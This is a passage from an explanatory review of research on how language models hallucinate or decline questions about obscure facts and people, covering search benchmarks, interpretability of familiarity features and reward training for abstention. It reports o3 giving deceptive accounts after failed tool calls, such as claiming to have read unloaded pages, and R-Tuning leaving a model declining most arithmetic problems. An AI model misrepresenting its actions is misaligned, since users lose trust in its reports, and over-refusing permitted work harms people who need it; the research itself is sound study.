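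The model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims. A grading program extracts the claims, opens the cited sources in full (including PDFs) and checks whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. On programming questions, where models rarely cite anything, the grader instead marks a whole reply as wrong if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist. In a sample of research answers, the grader agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether a source was correct and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

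Fan and colleagues ran two models both with and without search. The table gives their hallucination rates.

| | GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | GPT-5.2-thinking, search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Claude Opus 4.5, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
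| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by about 30% for GPT-5.2-thinking. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. These differences of two or three points could easily have arisen by chance, because the researchers checked at most 1,500 claims per model on legal cases and 600 replies on programming. It is safer to conclude that search didn't help on these tasks than that it did harm.

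Without search, GPT-5-thinking had an average hallucination rate of 64.8% on *HALLUHARD*, but only 3.7% of its claims about notable people in the biography test were wrong. These rates aren't directly comparable because *HALLUHARD* counts even a true statement as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, and a model without search has to cite from memory. Part of the benefit of search on this test therefore comes from letting the model see the source it cites, rather than from correcting factual errors.

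On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also separated the two kinds of failure. A claim can fail both checks, so the rates overlap.

| | Wrong or invented source | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search on | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | 7.0% | 29.5% |

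Web search removed about four fifths of the bad references from both models. It reduced unsupported claims much less, especially for GPT-5.2-thinking, which still made them about half the time. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have seen only a title and summary and filled in the rest. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Claude Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between the two. If so, some of Claude's advantage came from using sources it could read.

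The same thing could happen with an obscure person. A search might find a staff page that gives only a name and a department, and the assistant might cite it for a biography that also includes a birthplace and a doctorate. Readers would find this biography easier to believe than the old kind of invented one, because the link works and the person is real.

*HALLUHARD* also roughly compares the effect of search with that of a newer model. Moving from GPT-5-thinking to GPT-5.2-thinking without search lowered the average by 11.0 points, and turning on search then lowered it by another 15.6. Fan and colleagues did not test GPT-5-thinking with search, so their results can't show how much the two effects overlap.

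In the three domains that required citations, models also hallucinated more in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply appeared again later. A model that invents a detail about somebody in its first answer may rely on it in later answers unless it searches again.

### Questions that search can't answer

Often, no web page mentions an obscure person's birthday, employer or family. To test search in this situation, researchers need questions with true answers that neither the model nor the search engine can supply. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) draws such questions from the video game *Minecraft*, whose developers keep adding new items.

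The researchers built a searchable collection from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 700 questions that the collection could answer and 300 about things that the wiki described only later. One of the 300 was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. The researchers also gave the models the 300 questions without any documents and found no sign that the models had learned the answers in training.

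A model could decline to answer such a question, deny its premise or make up an answer. Gemma 4 31B, given the older pages, replied that they did not contain the answer, which counts as correctly declining. Qwen3 32B, given the same pages, replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no basis for saying that the item did not exist. Llama 3.3 70B, given no pages, made up a figure of 8.

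The experiment covered 27 models, some both with and without a reasoning step, which made 40 versions in all. Each version answered from memory, then with five passages from one search, and then with the option of up to two more rounds of searching if it judged the passages insufficient. The bottom two rows of the table cover the 700 questions answerable from the collection. The averages for attempted answers come from the results for the 40 versions.

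| | No search | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correctly declined | 17% | 56% | 46% |
| Unanswerable: denied that the thing exists | 32% | 14% | 18% |
| Unanswerable: gave an answer (the rest) | 51% | 30% | 36% |
| Answerable: attempted | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24% | 69% | 69% |

One search made the models decline more of the questions they couldn't answer and fewer of those they could. Greater caution can't explain this, because it would have made them decline more of both. The retrieved passages made the models more selective by showing them what information was available. For example, someone who has only a vague memory of a game may not be sure whether it has copper horse armor, but can rule it out after reading a list of the game's four kinds.

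Letting the models search again reversed about a quarter of the increase in declining and raised accuracy by less than one point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube after one search. After searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. An assistant that keeps searching for an obscure person could likewise answer with details about someone who has a similar name.

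The experiment doesn't show whether the extra searches caused the drop. The models also had more text to read, and in repeated search they were asked whether the passages were sufficient, which may have made them more inclined to answer. When the researchers gave 11 of the models ten passages instead of five from a single search, those models also declined less, so the amount of text probably matters.

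The questions also begin with a short scene from the game, such as a player jumping a fence on horseback. The search often returned passages about the scene instead of the missing fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenes, all ten models they retested declined to answer more often. Background details can therefore make search results look relevant when they are not. For example, a question about an obscure dentist in Leeds will bring up plenty of pages about Leeds and dentists.

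### An older and a newer small model on the same questions

The *DECLINECRAFT* results include GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, so readers can compare declining in two generations of models, with and without search.

| | GPT-4.1 mini, no search | GPT-4.1 mini, one search | GPT-5 mini, no search | GPT-5 mini, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correctly declined | 0% | 33% | 43% | 70% |
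| Answerable: declined | 0.1% | 0.4% | 24% | 2.4% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 35% | 73% | 38% | 74% |

On the unanswerable questions, using the newer model alone raised the rate of correctly declining to answer by 43 points, adding one search alone raised it by 33, and doing both raised it by 70. The combined gain was only about 6 points less than the sum of the separate gains, compared with 15.8 points less on OpenAI's biographies. The gains mostly added up because neither change alone came close to solving the problem. GPT-5 mini with search still failed to decline 30% of the unanswerable questions.

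Search also made the newer model much less likely to decline questions it could have answered. Without search, GPT-5 mini declined 24% of the answerable questions, often rightly, since it didn't know many of the answers. With search it declined only 2.4% of them, but far more of the unanswerable ones. GPT-4.1 mini declined almost nothing from memory, and search did not fully make up for that. GPT-5 mini's readiness to decline still made a 37-point difference after both models had seen the search results.

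GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini differ in more than age, because only GPT-5 mini reasons before it answers. Newer models also don't decline more often at every company. With one search, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 74% of the unanswerable questions when it reasoned first, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash declined 71%. Without search, they declined 7% and 4% respectively. Gemini 3 Flash was no better at declining unanswerable questions even though its accuracy from memory was higher, at 54% compared with 39% for the older model.

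Across all 27 models, Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's release date and how often it correctly declined after one search. Some recent Qwen models were among the worst, largely because they denied that the new items existed. A more lenient rule that counts such denials as declining changes the findings about release date but leaves those about search much the same. If the question were about a real person, such a denial would be a false claim that the person doesn't exist.

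The experiment has some limits as evidence about assistants. The models searched a fixed set of wiki pages instead of the web, all the questions concerned one game, and the instructions did not mention that the game might have changed since the pages were written. An assistant given this information might decline to answer more often and make fewer denials.

### Can search make a model less willing to decline?

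In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. Some of the unanswerable ones asked about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others assumed something false, such as that tigers lay eggs, or left out something essential, such as whether "Georgia" meant the country or the US state. The models could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

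Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the researchers report that it reduced the rate at which models correctly declined to answer by 12.8%. That is a relative figure, and it exaggerates the typical effect. Across the nine models, the rate averaged 53.6% without search and 47.7% with it, a drop of 5.9 percentage points. (The paper gives the average without search as 54.7%, which doesn't match its results for the individual models.) More than half of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

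The models had the most trouble with questions that left something out. They declined or asked for clarification on 27.7% of these without search and 22.0% with it. A question about somebody with a common name also leaves something out, like the one about Georgia. The search engine returns pages about one person or another, and the model may answer about the first person it finds instead of asking which one the user means.

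The drop contrasts with *DECLINECRAFT*, where one search more than tripled correct declining, but the two tests used different kinds of unanswerable question. Anyone can tell without searching that the 2030 World Cup has no winner yet, so search adds only distracting text. When the question is about copper horse armor, the model can't tell from the question that the answer is missing, and the search results help it find out. Questions about obscure people are usually more like the one about copper horse armor, except when several people share the name.

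The two studies agree about repeated searching. As Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search more, from no searches up to 19, most of the gain in accuracy came from the first search and there was none after about the seventh. Meanwhile, the model kept getting worse at declining questions it should decline. Xie and colleagues also found that models declined more often when the results included text saying that the answer was unknown. Such text exists for famous unsolved problems, but hardly anyone publishes a page saying that an obscure person's birthday is not on record, so the model has to notice that the information is missing.

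Models often fail to decline when the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) separates these cases from those in which the text is sufficient. When it was insufficient, the models still got many answers right, presumably with help from memory, but in many other cases they hallucinated instead of declining. The smallest model, Gemma 27B, had particular difficulty. The more recent models in *DECLINECRAFT* still answered 30% of the unanswerable questions after one search.

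Search also costs money, which gives developers a reason not to use it for everything. Xie and colleagues found that the average cost of a correct response doubled when the models could search, counting both the text a model reads and writes and a charge for each search. A developer might accept that cost for questions about people but not for questions about tigers. The assistant would then have to predict which questions need a search.

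### When the page is out of date

Even a page about the right person can be out of date. Many people appear online only on an old staff list or in a report of an event years ago. A model that relies on such a page may give a former employer as the current one.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how readily models follow outdated documents. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They took only the questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and asked them again with a genuine document that gave the old advice. A Llama model then got 30% of its questions wrong and a Qwen model 37%, even though the models were not told to trust the document. In a separate stress test, a single outdated document led GPT-5.5 to abandon 74 of its 83 correct medical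 answers.

When the document was up to date, four open models followed it in 97–100% of trials. They used what they read well but were poor at judging whether it still applied. In a further test on 50 cases, changing only the date of the question made little difference. Once the text stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50.

Ahmed and colleagues tested facts that the models already knew. When the question is about an obscure person, the model has no correct answer of its own for a web page to replace, but it also has nothing to check the page against. Staff pages almost never include an expiry date, so the model may repeat details that are no longer true. This error is not an invention, because it comes from a real source, and better judgment of what the model knows or more caution about guessing would do little to prevent it.

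### When the search fails

OpenAI also gave its models tasks that required tools such as a web browser, then disabled the tools or made them return error codes. Earlier models had invented information in this situation. o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking 11%. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did or what its reasoning concluded, so claiming to have read a page that never loaded would count even if the facts were right.

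Testing a model with a broken search tool shows how it behaves when it doesn't know something. When search works, a good answer may come entirely from the page the model found, so a model that would otherwise invent a biography looks the same as one that would decline. When search fails, both have only their memory and an error message, and what they do next depends on how they were trained to handle not knowing. The fall from 61% to 11% therefore can't be an effect of better search results.

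The fall doesn't prove that gpt-5-thinking is better at judging its own knowledge, because OpenAI had trained the model on tasks with disabled tools and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish them. The test resembles that training, and an error message is an easy cue to learn. A model could learn to report every error message honestly and still miss gaps in its own memory.

This behavior matters far more for obscure people than for famous ones. If search finds a useful page for a share s of the people that users ask about, the overall error rate is

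$$E = s\,e_1 + (1-s)\,e_0$$

where e₁ is the error rate when search succeeds and e₀ is the rate when it fails. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong when search finds a page. As an illustration, take o3's 61% and gpt-5-thinking's 11% as the error rates when it doesn't.

| | Wrong 61% of the time after a failed search | Wrong 11% of the time after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Notable people (search finds 98%) | 6.1% | 5.1% |
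| Obscure people (search finds 40%) | 38.6% | 8.6% |

The two models are almost indistinguishable on well-known people, but on obscure people one is wrong more than four times as often as the other, even though both have the same search engine. A test with search enabled would miss nearly all of this difference if it used only well-known names.

Other search failures are harder for a model to handle than an error message. An error message gives no information about the person, so the sensible response is to report the fault or try again. An empty list of results is itself a reason to decline. Most often, though, a search engine returns something, such as a namesake, a similar surname or a page about the person's town. The model then has to recognize that none of these results answers the question, and most versions in *DECLINECRAFT* had more trouble doing so after several searches than after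 one.

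## Studies of what happens inside the model when it declines

When a search fails, or when a model has no search tool, the network's internal computations determine whether it answers or declines. Researchers have studied this by recording the numbers a network computes while it processes a question, then changing some of them to see whether the reply changes.

### How to find a feature and test it

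Every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across the list that appear when the text involves a particular idea, such as basketball or uncertainty. They call such a pattern a feature.

A common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's numbers from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time:

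$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + b$$

Here x is the model's list of numbers, each d is one feature's pattern, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The autoencoder learns the features without a preset list of ideas, and researchers label each one afterwards by reading the text that activates it.

A feature that is active on unfamiliar names might have no effect on the reply. To test this, researchers add the pattern to the model's numbers while it is running, which they call steering:

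$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

A larger α means a stronger push, and a negative α suppresses the feature. If a push makes the model decline a question about a famous athlete, the feature can influence whether the model declines.

### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and calculated which features contributed to a given word of its reply. They tested the results by changing features in the real model.

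Michael Batkin is an invented name. When Haiku only had to continue a sentence about which sport Batkin plays, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked it in a conversation which sport he plays, it apologized and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Its knowledge was the same both times, so the difference must come from how it behaves as an assistant.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Other features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch this group on. A second group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens the effect and also seems to be on by default whenever a name appears. Features related to sport make the model more likely to name a sport instead, but they are too weak to prevent the apology.

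When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball". So Haiku declines by default unless the name activates features that suppress this group, and it doesn't have to detect that it lacks information about Batkin.

The researchers then forced the "known answer" features on for the question about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". Haiku had no search tool in these experiments, so at least some refusals to answer depend on an internal signal of familiarity.

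Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required activating features much more strongly than normal. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes.

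If the account is roughly right, training could make such a model invent less in two ways. It could strengthen the model's default of declining, which would make it more cautious. It could also make the "known answer" features match more closely what the model can recall, which would make it more selective.

The features for declining can respond to things other than a lack of knowledge. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, describes a Haiku model playing a small child. The role made an "I don't know" feature more active, even though the model had the knowledge to answer.

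### A familiar name and a missing fact

This mechanism should fail when a name is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features but the model doesn't know the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues found an example by asking Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he did not write. Several of the features active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined.

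They also asked Haiku about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. It replied that it could not confidently name a paper of his. None of the "known answer" features were active, and when the researchers forced them on, Haiku made up an answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, describes this failure as recognizing a name while knowing nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example is a little different, because Haiku apparently did know that he worked on deep learning, and its wrong answer was a plausible guess about someone in that field.

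Errors like this may be especially hard to detect by looking inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on something the model has learned about the subject from those that don't. The first kind arise through much the same internal process as correct answers, while the second kind look different. A detector that reads the model's internal state would therefore catch an invented birthplace for a complete stranger more easily than a plausible but false paper for a known researcher.

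The same mechanism could explain why Fan and colleagues found that models declined more often on invented artworks than on real, obscure ones. A real artist with a few gallery pages may be just familiar enough to weaken the model's default tendency to decline.

Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on made-up subjects and 15 types of fact. For some types, a model gets from the subject to the answer by something close to one fixed rule, which produces an answer even for a name the model has never seen. The closer a type of fact came to following such a rule, the more often models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. A model could therefore decline one question about an unfamiliar name and invent an answer to another.

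### Known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features of this kind in three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

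The researchers looked for features that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types of name. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features were also more active than the "known" ones on songs released after the models' training data ended.

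The researchers then asked the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one case it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss before the change. Changing the model so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" feature made it decline far less often. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

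The features also affected recall. Some parts of the network normally carry facts stored at the name's position to the end of the question, where the model chooses its next word. The "unknown" feature weakened this transfer, and the "known" feature strengthened it.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, but the same features changed how the assistant versions behaved. They suggest that assistant training uses a signal that already exists. If so, an older chatbot that made up biographies may have had a good signal that a name was unfamiliar, but no training that linked that signal to declining.

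### Does the model normally use these features?

Ferrando and colleagues' push was about twice as large as the model's entire internal state at that point. A push that strong can change the reply even if the model normally makes little use of the feature. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) checked this on the same Gemma 2 2B features. With the original method, the share of 400 questions about unknown names that the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. Instead setting the "unknown" feature near the top of its normal range, at the name only, raised that share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it far beyond that range raised the share by 12 points.

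Models decline more often when a name is unknown. To measure how much of that difference a feature accounted for, the researchers then copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known name, and did the reverse. They also tested a broader familiarity signal, the difference between the model's average internal states for known and unknown names.

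| | Share of the difference reproduced for known names | Share removed for unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| "Known" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Broader signal, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Broader signal, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Neither of the two single features had an effect clearly different from zero. The broader signal had a much larger effect. In Llama, copying it from an unknown name to a known one was almost enough to make the model treat the known name as unknown. Replacing the signal for unknown names had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. The evidence that familiarity influences declining is therefore fairly good, but no single feature controls it, and the mechanism differs between models. The same caution applies to the Batkin experiment, which also needed unusually strong pushes.

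Che and Li also showed that the "known" feature does not carry the facts themselves. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the model's whole internal state at the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying the "known" feature alone recovered none.

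### Familiarity is not knowledge

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and factual accuracy on the same people. He asked four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. He trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the famous names from the invented ones using the model's internal state before it starts to answer.

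| Parameters | Famous or invented? (AUROC of the probe) | Famous athletes described correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 |

The smallest model separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, but it described none of the famous athletes correctly under a strict standard that required all five of its answers about an athlete to pass. Some answers failed because they were cut short. Under a more lenient standard, the models described 6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes correctly. Small models often identified the athlete and then added false achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Among the famous athletes, no internal measure reliably predicted which ones a model would describe correctly.

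The models also declined only twice in 2,520 answers, although two thirds of those answers were about obscure or invented athletes. A signal of familiarity is therefore not enough by itself to make a model decline. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports a similar result. Probes could reliably distinguish known from unknown subjects, but the models strongly favored specific statements about both, even though a vaguer statement would have been true.

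Newer assistants could therefore decline more selectively without judging their own knowledge any better. Suppose a developer trained one of the Bielik models to decline whenever its familiarity signal was low. The model would stop inventing careers for unknown athletes while still answering about famous ones. A test of its replies would show a big gain in selectivity, even though the signal itself had not improved.

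Such a model would still make up achievements for Lewandowski. It would probably avoid doing so for very obscure people, because the Bielik models processed their names much more like invented names than famous ones. A simple measure of how concentrated a model's activity was separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but obscure from invented ones with only 0.70 to 0.82. However, the model would also withhold whatever it did know about little-known people, and *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that declining on the basis of familiarity leaves obscure subjects with fewer answers.

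### Too little pressure to decline, too late

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that turn such signals into a decision. In their ten open models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, they compared the score of the most likely first word of an answer with that of the most likely first word of a reply such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to give the kind of reply whose first word scored higher.

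To find the parts of the model that promote answering or declining, the researchers gave each part a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (on). They adjusted all the dials together so that the model would lean more towards answering answerable questions and declining unanswerable ones. They did this twice, once while pushing every dial towards 1 and once while pushing them all towards 0. A part that stayed on despite the push towards 0 promotes answering, and one that stayed off despite the push towards 1 promotes declining. In a typical model, only about 5% of the parts promoted either one.

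The parts that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network. Even when a model ended up declining, it usually leaned further towards answering until about 80% of the way through. The parts that promote declining mostly act after that and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

This is nearly the opposite of Haiku, where declining is the default and recognition has to override it. The difference may come from how the companies trained their models, or from the questions, which were not about unfamiliar people. Probably not all assistants share Haiku's default, and the Bielik models clearly don't.

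The researchers also amplified each group of parts by up to three times, and separately trained a small classifier to decide from the parts' activity whether the model should answer. The table gives averages across models, from which d′ and c are calculated. The classifier's 76% is derived from its accuracy, assuming half the questions were answerable.

| | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: declined | d′ (selectivity) | c (lower means more cautious) |
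|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 70% | 32% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Declining parts amplified | 80% | 42% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Answering parts amplified | 58% | 21% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Classifier decides | 76% | 13% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Amplifying either group changed how cautious the models were but barely changed their selectivity. The classifier was much more selective using only information the models had already computed, so the models could evidently have made better decisions with it.

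Some of the classifier's advantage comes from training on the same kinds of question. It was 12.2 points more accurate than the models' own decisions on the benchmarks it was trained on, and 6.9 points more accurate on two new ones. The second figure also includes two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

### Newer and larger models

None of these experiments compares an assistant with its successor, so they can't show whether the familiarity signal has improved between generations. The Bielik results make it less likely that early chatbots lacked the signal, since even a model with 1.5 billion parameters had it. But famous and invented names are easy to tell apart. Newer models may have become better at harder cases, such as a local politician whose name is familiar but whose birthplace they never learned.

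The largest models may also work differently. Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's size, but it was a lightweight model even by 2024 standards. In Gemma, the steering effects were weaker at 9 billion parameters than at 2 billion. Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features and similar tools in its 2026 safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so researchers with access to a frontier model could repeat the Batkin experiment on it. The work would be slow with 2025 methods, which took Anthropic a few hours of human effort to understand the mechanism behind a prompt of only tens of words.

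Many newer assistants also reason at length before they reply. Haiku's decision about Batkin was visible at the first word of its apology, but a model that reasons first can recall a few facts, reassess them and change course several times before its answer begins. A snapshot of its internal state at the end of the question would miss those steps.

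## Training experiments: teaching models to answer, decline or search

The Bielik models could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet they almost never declined to answer. A model needs further training to use this ability when responding. Developers can train it on examples of declining, or reward it for declining at the right time. They can also train it to search, which may change how it behaves without a search tool.

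### Teaching by example

Meta described an early method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on its open models of that year. Its engineers:

1. took a passage from the text on which they had trained Llama 3
2. had the model write a factual question about the passage
3. had the model answer the question several times
4. had the model check each answer against the passage and rate how informative it was
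5. had the model write a refusal wherever its answers were consistently informative but wrong, and used these refusals in training.

The training was meant to make the model "know what it knows", not to teach it new facts. Because the questions came from the training text, they could include facts that appeared there only once or twice, such as a line on a staff page. Models often invent answers about such facts, and tests that use made-up names don't cover them.

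R-Tuning, another method from 2024, also replaces answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version to compare with newer methods. They had a model answer each training question 256 times. If it never got the question right, they changed the target answer to "I don't know". They then trained the model on the revised dataset.

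Training a model on the true answers to questions it can't answer can reinforce hallucination. Wei and colleagues cite *Unfamiliar finetuning examples control how language models hallucinate*, by Kang and co-authors, for this finding, and their own results are consistent with it. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on true answers only, its average error rate without retrieved documents rose from 53% to 75%. The model had apparently learned to give a specific answer whether or not it knew one.

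R-Tuning lowered the error rate to 34%, but it also reduced accuracy from 32% to 20%. Accuracy fell further on arithmetic word problems, which were not part of the training, because the model had learned to decline far too broadly. It solved 83% of these problems before R-Tuning. Afterwards it solved 2% and declined 91%.

### Rewarding a model for declining

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Wei and colleagues compared two ways of scoring. Both gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but declining scored −1 under the first and 0 under the second.

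The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each reply's score with the group's average. If one reply invents an answer, another declines, and both lose a point, neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from them. If declining earns 0 instead, it scores higher than inventing an answer, so the model becomes more likely to decline. When another reply in the group is right, declining scores lower than that reply, and the model learns to answer.

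The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, answered without retrieved documents. The last column covers responses that were neither right nor wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Trained on true answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Rewarded, declining counts as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
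| Rewarded, declining earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last two rows come close to the experiment Naboulsi called for, in which only the reward changes. Changing the score for declining to answer cut the error rate by two thirds. This is good evidence that rewards can cause guessing, though it doesn't show which rewards commercial developers used.

The same two rows give a rough measure of selectivity. If the model trained with the three-outcome reward would otherwise have given the same answers as the model that always answers, it withheld 68% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones, a d′ of about 1.5. The same comparison between R-Tuning and the model trained only on true answers gives about 1.0. GPT-5-mini's d′ on SimpleQA was about 1.2, so ordinary reward training on a small open model can produce similar selectivity. These estimates assume that the models in each pair had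 the same knowledge, which may not be quite true.

Wei and colleagues conclude that their training made the model better at recognising what it doesn't know. The training may instead have taught the model to use a signal it already had. The model had some of this information before any training, since taking the most common of several replies reduced its errors and made it decline more often.

The method also worked on larger models, with smaller gains. On one question set, with retrieved documents, it cut the error rate from 45% to 22% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 27% to 18% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average error rate fell from 29% to 21%, while accuracy stayed at 51%. *TIAR* (2026) still described the method as the state of the art in May 2026, and most successors since then have used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Rewarding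 Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for declining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

One of the smaller successors, *Abstain-R1* (2026), adds a reward for explaining what is missing from an unanswerable question. This could help when several people share a name, because the model could ask which one the user means.

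### Rewarding honest confidence instead

A developer can also train a model to state how sure it is. Damani and co-authors proposed a reward that Wei and colleagues summarise as

$$r = k - (q - k)^2$$

where k is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states, from 0 to 1. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence costs only 0.01. If the model has a chance p of being right, its average reward is highest when q equals p, so honest confidence pays best.

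This rewards calibration directly, but it doesn't teach the model to decline. A model trained this way still answers every question, and will give a stranger's birthday with 1% confidence. A product could hide answers below a confidence cut-off, but how well that worked would depend on how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Without a cut-off, users would have to notice the number and take it seriously.

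### How much caution does a reward produce?

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one set of questions, with retrieved documents. The second column gives the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than declining. Accuracy is calculated from the published scores.

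| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by about one point. Raising it again reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. The first increase was clearly worthwhile, but the second makes sense only if a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one.

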